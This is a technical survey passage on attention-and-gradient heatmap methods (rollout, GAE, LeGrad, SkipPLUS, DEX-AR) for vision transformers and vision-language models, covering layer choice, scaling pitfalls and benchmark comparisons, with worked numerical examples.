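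Models with shifted windows, such as the Swin Transformer, compute attention within small square windows, so each row of the attention map covers only the patches in one window. The program has to put the windows back together and undo the shift that alternate layers apply. These models also have no [CLS] token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues averaged each column over the queries and heads to show how much attention each patch receives.

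That average can't be used to compare windows. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so every window of 49 patches receives 49 units of attention in total, whether it shows a dog or empty sky. Gradients can distinguish the windows because they depend on how much each window's output affects the score.

Next, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Wall and colleagues list bilinear and nearest-neighbour interpolation as the usual methods. Nearest-neighbour shows each patch as a flat square, while bilinear blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs. The blobs look more natural but suggest detail that the model never produced. With 16-pixel patches, a smooth edge that seems to follow a dog's ear comes from only a few numbers. Showing the flat squares next to the smooth version makes the real resolution visible.

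The last step is usually min-max scaling, done separately for each image. Like dividing by the maximum, this makes a weak map look as strong as a strong one. Subtracting the minimum can also create contrast where there was almost none. For example, the values (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49) are nearly uniform, but they scale to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), so the last patch looks irrelevant even though its original value is 96% of the highest.

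If a map has negative values, min-max scaling shifts zero. The values (−0.2, 0, 0.6) become (0, 0.25, 1), so a patch with no effect appears to support the class. Dividing by the largest absolute value keeps zero in place.

Maps being compared across images, classes or words should share one scale. Some programs cap the brightest 1% of cells before scaling so that a single cell doesn't dim the rest. On a 14 × 14 grid, the cap affects about two cells, which may be enough to hide an attention sink. The caption should therefore mention the cap and the original minimum and maximum.

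## Choosing a layer or combining layers

A base-sized ViT has 12 layers, and each gives a different heatmap for the same score, query token and patches. No single depth is ideal, because tokens mix as they pass through the network. A heatmap places the value of column 30 on patch 30. This is accurate in the first layer, where token 30 holds only the patch's own pixels and position, but every attention step adds content from other tokens. If each layer keeps 90% of a token's content and draws the other 10% from other tokens, only $0.9^{11}$, or about 31%, of token 30's content comes from its own patch when it enters the twelfth layer, and most of what [CLS] receives from it there comes from other parts of the image.

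Real networks don't mix tokens at a fixed rate, but Wall and colleagues also say that repeated self-attention weakens the strict link that convolutional feature maps preserve between a token and its place in the image.

In early layers, each column of the attention map still corresponds to its patch, but the tokens hold mostly local detail, and little of it relates to the target yet. In the first layer, [CLS] starts as the same learned vector for every image, so its query is always the same and its attention varies only with the patches' keys. The gradient at an early layer also passes back through all the later layers, so it is a linear estimate of a long nonlinear computation.

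In fusion encoders such as ALBEF and BLIP, however, every cross-attention layer reads the final output of the image encoder, so the image columns are already fully mixed in the first fusion layer. Only the text side changes with depth. Choosing an early fusion layer therefore doesn't restore the link between a column and its patch.

### Twelve layers on one photograph

Wall and colleagues drew their terrier heatmaps for all 12 layers of a ViT-B/16, the base-sized model with 16-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet. The target class was the model's top prediction, which was correct. For each layer, they drew maps from the attention weights and from the other candidate tensors, and included raw [CLS] attention for comparison.

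Maps from intermediate layers often located the dog more plausibly than those from the last layer. Some maps looked almost inverted, and some last-layer maps were nearly blank because they relied on patch-token gradients, which vanish in that layer.

The grid covers only one photograph, one model and one class, so it isn't a benchmark, and Wall and colleagues don't present it as one. The idea that intermediate layers are better in general is a hypothesis that would need many more images to test.

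### Adding up the layers

The simplest way to avoid choosing is to compute the clamped entrywise products in every layer and add them:

$$m_j=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h}A^{(l,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}}\right).$$

*Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) uses a sum of this form with two changes. It replaces each softmax weight with $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the sigmoid of the dot product $s$ that enters the softmax. It also simplifies the gradient by following it back from the classifier along the skip connections, which carry the [CLS] token past each later attention step. This omits how a change in [CLS] would affect what it attends to later.

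The sigmoid is meant to reduce isolated peaks. In the Grad-ECLIP example, dot products of 8, 5, 4 and 2 gave very unequal softmax weights, but their sigmoids all lie between 0.88 and 1. Because these values are so similar, the gradients determine most of the heatmap.

Leem and Seo still use gradients with respect to the softmax weights. They argue that the mismatch is trivial because converting these to gradients with respect to the sigmoid values would multiply them by about one. That isn't true in general. For small softmax weights, the conversion factor is proportional to $(1+e^{s})^2$, where $s$ is the patch's dot product, so the factor is about 18 times as large for a dot product of 2 as for a dot product of 0. The method may still produce useful maps, but its values are not first-order estimates of each patch's contribution.

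They tested it with a base-sized ViT on the ImageNet validation images that the model classified correctly. To locate objects, they scaled each heatmap to between 0 and 1, kept everything above 0.5, and compared the resulting boxes with boxes drawn by people. The last column of the table comes from a separate test that removes pixels gradually and tracks the model's confidence. It reports the area between the confidence curve for removing pixels with the lowest heatmap values first and the curve for removing those with the highest values first. Higher is better in every column.

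| Heatmap | Overlap with human boxes (IoU) | Precision | Recall | Area between removal curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.089 | 0.477 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.065 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.733 | 0.466 | 0.269 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.203 | 0.911 | 0.218 | 0.340 |
| Attention Guided CAM | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.628 | 0.369 |

The fixed threshold of 0.5 favours broad heatmaps. A map with one very bright spot loses almost everything else, which probably explains why the 2020 method has the highest precision but low recall. The pixel-removal test uses only the ranking of the pixels, with no threshold, and there Attention Guided CAM leads the 2020 method only slightly. The comparison also changes the sigmoid, the gradient and the number of layers together, so it can't show how much the summing alone contributed.

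### Multiplying attention maps: rollout

A sum of [CLS] rows misses indirect routes. If patch $a$ reads patch $b$ in one layer and [CLS] reads $a$ in the next, $b$ receives no heat for it. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows such routes by multiplying attention maps. With $\bar A_l$ for the head-averaged attention map of layer $l$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, a common version is

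$$R_0=I,\qquad R_l=\left(\tfrac12\bar A_l+\tfrac12 I\right)R_{l-1}.$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content. After the last layer, the [CLS] row of $R_L$ gives the heatmap.

*GMAR* (2025), which describes a gradient-based variant of rollout, writes plain rollout as a product of the matrices $A_l+I$. Omitting the factor of 1/2 from each matrix only rescales the result. But the order of multiplication matters, and the product sign alone doesn't specify it. Each later layer's matrix has to go on the left, because the reversed product traces routes backwards through the network.

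Rollout contains no target score, so it gives the same heatmap for "dog" and "sofa". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but values rollout for staying close to the forward pass, since attention maps are part of how the model routes information. But rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, and it assumes that the residual connection and attention each supply half of every token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's output as a description of propagation through attention rather than of how the tokens change.

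Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from each input token. They estimate that for $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, computation grows with $Ln^2$ for rollout and $L^2n^4$ for flow. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second expression is over 400,000 times the first.

### Propagating gradient-weighted attention

GAE makes rollout depend on the target. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace each attention map with its clamped, head-averaged product with the gradient:

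$$A'_l=\frac1H\sum_h\max\!\left(0,\ A^{(l,h)}\odot\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}}\right),\qquad R\leftarrow R+A'_lR,$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the program updates it from the first layer to the last.

An example with three tokens, [CLS], $a$ and $b$, shows what the multiplication adds. In the first layer's $A'$, the [CLS] row has 0.1 for both $a$ and $b$, and the row for $a$ has 0.5 for $b$. In the last layer's $A'$, the [CLS] row has 0.6 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. All other entries are zero. After the first layer, the row of $R$ for [CLS] is (1, 0.1, 0.1) and the row for $a$ is (0, 1, 0.5). The last layer adds 0.6 times the row for $a$ and 0.1 times the row for $b$, which is still (0, 0, 1), to the [CLS] row, which becomes (1, 0.7, 0.5).

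| Rule | Heat on $a$ | Heat on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the [CLS] rows | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Propagation | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Propagation gives $b$ an extra 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 because $a$ had already attended to $b$ when [CLS] attended to $a$. Multiplying the two layers in the wrong order would omit this term and give the same result as the sum.

#### What the products measure

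The gradient in the first layer already accounts for every later step, including how strongly [CLS] attends to $a$. With one head per layer, the entry 0.5 is therefore itself an estimate of how much the score would fall if $a$ had not attended to $b$. Multiplying it by 0.6 counts the last step twice, so the extra 0.3 is not a first-order estimate of what $b$ contributed through $a$.

If everything after the first layer were linear and the last layer's attention stayed fixed, 0.5 of the 0.6 that [CLS] gets from $a$ would have come from $b$. Crediting each patch with its own content would give $a$ 0.2 and $b$ 0.7. Propagation moves the heatmap toward these values but still credits $a$ with all the content it passed on.

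Counting gradients more than once also makes the heatmap depend on the scale of the score. Doubling the score doubles every entry of $A'$, so direct terms double and two-step terms quadruple. In the example, $a$ then gets 1.4 and $b$ gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.6, so the peak moves to $b$. If every entry were instead a tenth of its original size, $a$ would get 0.07 and $b$ would get 0.023, almost the same ratio as in the plain sum.

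Multiplying the score by a constant only rescales the heatmap for one layer or a sum over layers. With GAE, it can also change the pattern, for example when CLIP's cosine similarity is divided by a temperature of 0.01. Differentiating a matching probability instead of the difference between the two matching logits can also change the GAE pattern. Anyone who publishes a GAE heatmap should therefore state the exact score, including its scale.

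#### Propagation through cross-attention

For models that combine text and images, GAE keeps separate matrices. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ record mixing within the text and within the image, and both start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ records what text tokens have taken from image tokens, and starts at zero. Text self-attention updates it by $R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+A'R^{ti}$, so image information that a word has collected can move on to [CLS]. A cross-attention layer applies

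$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}A'\,\bar R^{ii}.$$

In models where image tokens also attend to text, a matrix $R^{it}$ records how text tokens influence image tokens, and each cross-attention layer also adds $A'R^{it}$ to $R^{tt}$. A fusion encoder like ALBEF's needs neither $R^{it}$ nor this update, because only text tokens attend to image tokens. The [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$ gives the heatmap.

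The bars stand for a normalization that subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by its sum, and adds the identity matrix back. Gradient-weighted values are usually small, so Chefer and colleagues use this normalization because they want a token's own content and its context to count equally.

Equal weight is a strong assumption. Suppose [CLS] attends to patch $a$ with a product of 0.4 and to patch $b$ with 0.1 in the only cross-attention layer, and has attended to no other text tokens. In the image encoder, $a$ attended only to $b$, and $b$ only to itself, each with a product of 0.01. Without normalization, the heatmap is about (0.4, 0.105). With normalization, both values of 0.01 become 1 and the heatmap is (0.4, 0.6), so the peak moves to $b$. Real patches attend to many others, which spreads the added heat over the image, but with normalization the total added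 heat still doesn't depend on how much mixing took place.

The transposed matrix $(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}$ can also mislead, because it adds to a text token's row the image regions attended to by other tokens that had already received information from that token. For example, if "dog" has attended to [CLS] and then attends to a patch, the patch gains relevance in the [CLS] row, even though no information from the patch has reached [CLS] yet. If no later self-attention step carries that information to [CLS], the relevance can't explain the score.

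#### How well propagation does

Chefer and colleagues compared GAE with pooled Grad-CAM from the last layer, rollout and raw last-layer attention, using a base-sized ViT on the ImageNet validation set. They removed parts of each image, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring parts, and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

| Heatmap for the predicted class | Coldest first (higher is better) | Hottest first (lower is better) |
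|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 41.52 | 34.06 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| GAE | 54.61 | 17.32 |

In *Vision Transformer Interpretability via Prediction of Image Reflected Relevance Among Tokens*, Sago and Hotta (2024) also found that last-layer Grad-CAM performed much worse than rollout on a ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM scored 26.48 in their deletion test, where lower is better, and rollout scored 16.80.

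The gap between Grad-CAM and GAE reflects more than the effect of combining layers, because the Grad-CAM baseline pools its gradients and GAE doesn't. Comparing raw attention with rollout isolates that effect better, since neither uses gradients and both average the heads. Rollout's 7.5-point gain in the first column therefore comes mainly from using all the layers. Rollout can do this well without a target because ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and most of what [CLS] collects is likely to concern that object.

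Rollout performs far worse than the other methods when an image contains several objects. Chefer and colleagues turned heatmaps for DETR's detections into masks on 5,000 MSCOCO images. GAE reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 2.3 for last-layer Grad-CAM and 0.1 for rollout. Even GAE's masks were rough, since a mask needed an IoU of only 0.2 to count as correct and the published results exclude small objects.

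GAE also did best on LXMERT, a question-answering model with cross-attention in both directions. On 10,000 question-image pairs, the model largely kept its accuracy after Chefer and colleagues removed over 80% of the image tokens, starting with those GAE scored lowest. However, they left the questions intact, and the model can answer some of them without the image.

### Reading a score at every layer

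Rather than trace every layer's effect on the final output, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, read a separate score from each layer. They average all of a layer's output tokens and apply the final classifier to the result, as if the network ended there. For CLIP, the text vector takes the classifier's place. If $z_i^{(l)}$ is token $i$ after layer $l$, and $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for class $c$, then

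$$s^{(l)}=w_c\cdot\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}z_i^{(l)},\qquad m_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H(N+1)}\sum_h\sum_{i=0}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial s^{(l)}}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\right).$$

Each gradient now passes back through only the rest of its own layer. Every token contributes to the average, so every query row has a gradient, and LeGrad averages over all the rows instead of selecting the [CLS] row.

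However, for all but the last layer, $s^{(l)}$ is a score that the model never uses, computed with weights trained for the final output. Even in the last layer, $s^{(l)}$ differs from the ordinary output of a model that classifies from [CLS]. A LeGrad heatmap therefore shows which patches would push each layer's tokens towards the class, and these may not be the patches that the model's prediction relied on.

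LeGrad also doesn't multiply the gradients by the attention weights, so a patch with a gradient of 4 and an attention weight of 0.001 appears hotter on the map than one with a gradient of 3 and a weight of 0.6. The map shows where more attention would raise the score, whether or not the model attended there. This keeps attention sinks from dominating just because their weights are large. Leaving out the weights is also consistent with the finding that Grad-ECLIP worked well on CLIP even with gradients alone.

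LeGrad has some of the bias ambiguity because it clamps gradients. Without clamping, it too would avoid the ambiguity, since adding a constant to a row's gradients shifts all columns equally and min-max scaling removes the shift.

LeGrad reached a point-based mIoU of 48.4 with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 on the OpenImagesV7 validation images, which have human-labelled points for 5,827 classes. Rollout scored 8.8, and GAE and pooled attention-map Grad-CAM from the last layer both scored 5.9. LeGrad's lead over GAE was much smaller in the removal test on ImageNet with the correct class as the target. It scored 52.3 against 49.3 when the coldest regions were removed first, and 14.0 against 17.7 when the hottest were removed first, where lower is better. The OpenImagesV7 test cuts each heatmap at 0.5, which suits broader maps, and LeGrad probably produces these by averaging over rows, heads and layers.

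LeGrad is also faster than GAE because it adds layer maps instead of multiplying large matrices. On ViT-B/16, Bousselham and colleagues measured 96 images per second for LeGrad, 21 for GAE and 103 for last-layer Grad-CAM.

#### How many layers LeGrad needs

The supplement to *LeGrad* tests clamping and the use of intermediate layers separately, on two larger OpenCLIP models. The scores are again areas under the accuracy curve on ImageNet, with the correct class as the target.

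| Version | ViT-L/14, coldest first | ViT-L/14, hottest first | ViT-H/14, coldest first | ViT-H/14, hottest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, no clamping | 47.81 | 20.80 | 57.57 | 21.73 |
| Last layer only, clamped | 49.32 | 19.95 | 59.55 | 19.50 |
| All layers, no clamping | 52.01 | 16.80 | 60.28 | 18.26 |
| All layers, clamped | 54.48 | 15.23 | 61.72 | 18.26 |

Using all layers improves every score, with larger gains on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-H/14. The description is not entirely clear about whether "last layer only" means using a single layer's map or using every layer's map but always differentiating the final score. Only the first would directly test how the number of layers affects the scores.

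Bousselham and colleagues varied how many layers LeGrad averages. On OpenImagesV7, adding layers improved results for all three models they tried, up to a plateau. In the ImageNet removal test, more layers helped ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, but ViT-B/16 did best with fewer. They suggest that larger models gather information into the [CLS] token over more layers.

Averaging layers improved ordinary token-feature Grad-CAM much less. In the supplement, its OpenImagesV7 score on ViT-B/16 is 8.72 with one layer and 9.51 with several. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the small gain to token features having different ranges in different layers, which makes some layers count more than others in the average.

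### Leaving out the early layers

Some layers may add more noise than information. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, propose a sum that works with any attribution method $E$, a method that assigns each input token a share of the output. Let $f_l$ be the part of the network from layer $l$ onwards and $x_l$ the tokens that enter it, with layers numbered from 0. The two versions are

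$$\mathrm{PLUS}=\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}E(f_l,x_l),\qquad \mathrm{SkipPLUS}=\sum_{l=\lceil L/2\rceil}^{L-1}E(f_l,x_l).$$

PLUS treats each layer's tokens in turn as the input and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS does this only for the second half of the network. In a 12-layer model, its formula drops the first six layers, but the accompanying text describes dropping five.

Mehri and colleagues tested both on three classifiers: EVA Large with 14-pixel patches, a base-sized ViT with 8-pixel patches, and a base-sized ViT for bone X-rays. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images for the first two and 2,000 X-rays from the MURA collection for the third. Besides inserting and deleting patches, they compared heatmaps with human-drawn outlines on another 5,000 ImageNet images.

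When the starting layers were removed from the sum one at a time, the first and middle layers stood out as starting points. SkipPLUS with DecompX, a method that tracks each token's contribution forward through the network, gave the best overall results except for insertion on EVA Large, where a different method that uses PLUS did better. Starting DecompX at a later layer also reduced the noise in its maps, though the best layer was hard to predict.

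This supports leaving out early layers, but not specifically for attention-map Grad-CAM, because DecompX works differently. When summing didn't help, it usually did little harm, so it is a reasonable first choice for entrywise products too. Mehri and colleagues note that replacing GAE's matrix multiplication with PLUS gives GradSAM, an existing method.

Multiplying layers can also make a heatmap vanish. ALTI with rollout, which multiplies clamped layer maps, produced an almost entirely zero map on the base-sized ViT and did worse than a random map, but it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc showed the reverse pattern. GAE's maps did not vanish on any of the three models, but in an example on EVA Large they looked worse than ordinary Grad-CAM.

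Scaling each layer's map before adding them can undo the benefit of a sum. Suppose two early layers each give patches $a$ and $b$ the values (0.001, 0.003), and a late layer gives (0.6, 0.1). The plain sum is (0.602, 0.106), and the late layer dominates. If each map is first divided by its maximum, the sum becomes about (1.67, 2.17), and the peak moves to $b$, the patch with the higher value in the weak early layers. Mehri and colleagues advise against this kind of scaling for ViTs because it gives noisy early layers as much influence as later ones.

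### Whether the best layer transfers

A layer that works well in one model may not work in another, even when the two have the same architecture. Bousselham and colleagues compared three ViT-L/14 models trained with the same loss but on different data. They used object outlines from PASCAL VOC images to measure how strong LeGrad's gradients were inside the objects at each layer. The last layer contributed most in OpenAI's model and in the model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs, though the LAION model also relied more on its middle layers. In MetaCLIP, the second-to-last layer contributed most.

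The benefit of combining layers doesn't transfer reliably either. Bousselham and colleagues repeated the comparison of raw attention and rollout on OpenCLIP models, where the result was the opposite of what Chefer and colleagues had found for an ImageNet classifier:

| Model | Last-layer attention, coldest / hottest first | Rollout, coldest / hottest first |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet classifier | 45.55 / 23.99 | 53.10 / 20.05 |
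| ViT-B/16, OpenCLIP | 46.97 / 20.23 | 44.36 / 23.03 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP | 47.14 / 23.49 | 40.46 / 29.46 |
| ViT-H/14, OpenCLIP | 54.42 / 29.25 | 49.37 / 32.91 |
| ViT-bigG/14, OpenCLIP | 56.56 / 31.25 | 38.44 / 48.72 |

Rollout improves both scores for the classifier and worsens both for all four CLIP models. Architecture alone can't explain this, since the first two models have the same size and patch width but were trained differently. A rule that helps with one of them still needs to be tested on the other.

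In fusion encoders, the layer seems to matter at least as much. Luo and colleagues found that BLIP's scores depended heavily on the layer, and through a search they chose layer 8 for BLIP but layer 2 for BridgeTower. Wall and colleagues' BLIP maps also changed considerably from layer to layer, but they are a visual example without scores. ALBEF's heatmaps come from a middle layer too, so for a new fusion encoder, a middle layer is sensible only as a starting point.

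### Choosing by eye

A user who sees 12 heatmaps, one per layer, may pick the one that looks right. That heatmap is then useless as evidence that the model used the object, because the user chose it to match their expectations. Suppose an object covers a quarter of the image and each layer's hottest patch falls at a random place, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 12 peaks lands on the object is $1-0.75^{12}$, or about 97%. Real layers are not independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but some layer is still likely to produce a convincing heatmap by chance.

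Choosing a layer by eye can also hide the errors that heatmaps are supposed to reveal. If a model recognizes boats mainly by the water around them, the layer whose map covers the water is the informative one, but a user who expects the map to cover the boat will discard it. Wall and colleagues warn that authors can do this without intending to, especially when a paper says it "uses Grad-CAM" without naming the layer.

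The user should therefore fix the layer, or the rule for combining layers, before looking at the image being explained. If the choice requires data, the user should make it using other images and a stated criterion. As with the choice of head, human-drawn outlines are a suitable criterion for a map meant to locate objects, while a removal test on the model is better for a map meant to explain a score.

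## Models that generate text from image tokens

LLaVA and similar models put image patches and words into one sequence, so the user has to extract the text-to-patch attention from each head's square map. If the prompt template puts 5 tokens before the image, the image supplies 576 tokens, and 40 text tokens follow, the map has 621 rows and columns, and the patches occupy columns 6 to 581. The user can then reshape those 576 entries in a text token's row, such as row 600, into a 24 × 24 grid.

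Published formulas often simplify this step. *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026), for instance, takes the first entries of the row, which is correct only if the image comes first. In the example, the first 576 entries include five template tokens and omit the last five patches, but they still fill the grid, so the code raises no error. The first token is also usually a strong attention sink, so it would appear as a bright cell in the top left corner of the picture.

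With causal attention, image tokens placed before the question can't attend to it, so their vectors are the same whichever question follows. The question can change the heatmap only through the attention rows of later text tokens and through the gradients. PaliGemma is an exception because its image and prompt tokens attend to one another.

The softmax also covers both the image patches and the text tokens. Suppose a row gives two patches a weight of 0.1 each and the text tokens 0.8, with gradients of 2 and 1 for the patches and 4 for the text. Attention times gradient is 0.2 and 0.1 for the patches and 3.2 for the text. A heatmap of the image shows two supporting patches, the first at full brightness, although the image accounts for only about 9% of the total. Moving attention from the text to either patch would lower the score, because the text has the larger gradient. The caption should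 therefore state the image's share of the total.

### Which output to differentiate

A text generator computes a new set of logits at every step, one for each token in its vocabulary. The simplest target is the logit of one generated token, such as "yellow" in the answer "It is yellow". Like a class logit, it includes evidence shared with rivals such as "green", which the log-probability removes. If $g_v$ is the gradient of token $v$'s logit and $p_v$ its probability, then

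$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial A}=(1-p_v)\,(g_v-\bar g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of all the other tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities.

To explain a whole answer, the user can sum the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the log-probability of the answer. The factor $1-p_v$ scales each token's contribution. Suppose the model gives "It", "is" and "yellow" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.6, and that at one patch $g_v-\bar g$ is 2 for all three. Their contributions are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, so the heatmap mostly reflects "yellow". A sum of logits lacks this factor, so "It" and "is" can contribute as much as "yellow".

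However, the factor would also shrink the contribution of "yellow" to 0.02 if the model were 99% sure of that word, even if the image clearly supported it. Using the difference between two logits, such as "yellow" minus "green", avoids this problem and shows more specifically which parts of the image favor one word over the other.

When token scores are summed over an answer, each score takes the earlier words as given. Once the model has written "suit", it may complete "suitcase" from the text alone. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) identifies this dependence on language as one of the main difficulties in explaining free-form answers. In its heatmaps for whole answers, models that process the image at several resolutions focused on finer details, while models with several image encoders covered broader regions.

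### Which row to take

The model predicts each token from the row before it. For the question "What colour is the shirt?" and the answer "It is yellow", the gradients of the logit for "yellow" are:

| Row of the attention map | What the model predicts from it | Gradient in the last layer | Gradient in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shirt" in the question | Nothing that the answer uses | Zero | Yes |
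| Last token of the prompt | "It" | Zero | Yes |
| "It" | "is" | Zero | Yes |
| "is" | "yellow" | Yes | Yes |
| "yellow" | End of the answer | Zero | Zero |

The row for "yellow" has no gradient in any layer because the model predicts "yellow" from the row before it. A program that takes this row by mistake produces a blank Grad-CAM map, which makes the off-by-one error easy to detect. The error would be harder to notice in a raw attention map, where the row would look normal but show what the model attended to when it predicted the end of the answer.

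The row for "shirt" has no gradient in the last layer for the same reason as a patch's row in a ViT. The information "shirt" collects from the image in that layer can affect only the prediction made from "shirt", which isn't part of the target. In earlier layers, later tokens can attend to "shirt" and pass on what it collected. Its row in those layers shows which patches contributed to the answer through that word, while the row for "is" shows which patches contributed directly.

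### A map for each word of a question about a chart

Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, adapted Attention Guided CAM to questions about charts. Their algorithm runs the model once, takes the highest logit at each of the $S$ positions in the sequence, and adds these logits up:

$$y=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\max_v z_{s,v}.$$

The algorithm then multiplies attention by clamped gradients and sums the result over the heads, then over a chosen range of layers. Finally, it selects the row for one prompt token, keeps the entries for image tokens, rescales them and overlays them on the chart. It can use a sigmoid instead of the softmax, as Leem and Seo did. This added noise on charts, so Dong and Crisan mostly kept the softmax.

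Because the target sums a prediction from every position, even the last layer has gradients in the rows of prompt words. But those gradients mostly don't concern the answer. With 576 image tokens and 20 others, the sum has 596 terms, and only the final position's term predicts the first token of the answer. The rest are the model's top guesses at positions where nobody uses its output.

Including predictions of the question's words in the summed target can change which patch is hottest. Suppose the row for "internet" gives the same attention to two patches, one showing an axis label and one showing a bar. The model's guess at the next word of the question has gradients of 0.8 at the label and 0.1 at the bar, while the first token of the answer has gradients of 0.1 and 0.3. The summed target gives 0.9 and 0.4, so the label is hotter. Restricting the sum to the positions that predict the answer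 would fix this, making the bar hotter.

Dong and Crisan applied the algorithm to four open models on the 12 questions of the mini-VLAT, a short test of chart reading. ChartGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about charts, answered about 58% of the questions correctly over ten runs. LLaVA-1.5-7B and two Janus-Pro models averaged between 20% and 41%.

One question was about the average internet speed in Japan. In all four models, the maps for "speed" and "Japan" highlighted matching text in the bar chart. Only ChartGemma's maps also highlighted the bar for Japan, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. A link between the maps and performance is plausible, but the matching text could also have helped the models predict the next word of the question.

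A separator token just before the answer often gave the map that best matched the answer. This is consistent with the table of gradients, because the model predicts the first token of the answer from the separator's row.

A map that highlighted the right region didn't guarantee a right answer. Asked which city's metro system had the most stations, ChartGemma answered "Beijing", although its map was hottest at Shanghai, the correct answer. Small changes in wording also affected the maps. After Dong and Crisan replaced "decreasing" with "falling", the map for that word no longer marked the downward part of the line. For a question about the rise in the oil price between April and August, adding step-by-step instructions made the map hotter at both months and led to the correct answer.

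Different layers highlighted different parts of the charts, and layer 13 of ChartGemma gave the clearest maps. Dong and Crisan judged this by eye and describe their observations as mainly qualitative. The maps are useful for finding possible errors in chart reading, which a user can then test by changing the chart or the question.

### Relevancy for image and text

Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) present *LVLM-Interpret*, an interactive tool that shows raw attention for any layer and head and computes GAE maps for each generated token. In their case study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they propagated relevancy through the language model's self-attention layers, starting from its input tokens. The resulting row of relevancy scores covers both patches and words, so it can be used to compare image and text relevancy.

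In one example, the model was shown the same picture of a garbage truck twice and answered that the door was open or closed depending on how the question was phrased. The words "open" and "closed" had higher relevancy to the text than to the image. In another example, the model correctly named the colour of a man's yellow shirt however the question was phrased, and its answer changed to match when the shirt was recoloured purple or green. Here, relevancy to the image was higher. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues suggest that a model is easier to manipulate when text relevancy dominates.

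The examples fit this idea, but high text relevancy doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. By the middle layers, the words in the question already contain information from the patches. GAE passes some of their relevancy back to the image but still gives the words full credit for the information they passed on. Recolouring the shirt is stronger evidence because it shows directly that the answer depended on the image.

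### DEX-AR

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) adapts LeGrad's approach to text generators. For each generated token, the method computes the token's logit at every layer from the hidden state at the current position. It differentiates this logit with respect to that layer's attention map, then keeps the image columns of the last row. The paper describes this row as the token "being predicted", but in the notation of the table above, it is the row before that token.

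DEX-AR gives each head a weight based on its largest gradient over the patches and its largest gradient over the text tokens:

$$w_h=\max\!\Big(0,\ \max_{j\in\text{image}}G^{(h)}_j-\max_{j\in\text{text}}G^{(h)}_j\Big).$$

The heatmap is the sum of the heads' patch gradients over all layers, multiplied by these weights. Suppose head 1 has gradients of (4, 1, 0) on three patches and a largest text gradient of 2, while head 2 has gradients of (1, 3, 2) on the patches and a largest text gradient of 5. Head 1 gets a weight of 2 and head 2 gets zero, so the heatmap is (8, 2, 0). If both weights were 1, it would be (5, 4, 2). Head 2's gradient of 3 on patch 2 doesn't count because the head has a larger gradient on a word.

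These head weights avoid the bias ambiguity of pooled weighting because adding a constant to all the gradients in a row shifts both maxima equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Such a constant can still affect the heatmap once the program clamps the gradients used in it. The main formula omits this clamp, but the ablation shows that the published scores were computed with it.

To produce one heatmap for a whole answer, DEX-AR weights each token in a similar way, using the largest gradients across all heads and layers, and then takes the weighted sum of the rescaled token heatmaps. In one example, the heatmap for "suit" covered a pile of suitcases, while the heatmap for "case" was almost zero because the model could complete the word from the text.

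To test this filter, Bousselham and colleagues used fixed sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car" for images from PASCAL VOC. The share of heat inside the target objects was 45% without either weighting, 63% with head weights alone and 95% with both. Filler words are easy to separate from object names in these artificial sentences, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary answers.

#### Comparison with Grad-CAM on hidden states

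The baseline labelled Grad-CAM in *DEX-AR* doesn't use attention maps. It multiplies the hidden states of the image tokens by the gradients of the final logit, clamps the products and adds them up over the features:

$$E_i=\sum_k\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z_{ik}}Z_{ik}\right).$$

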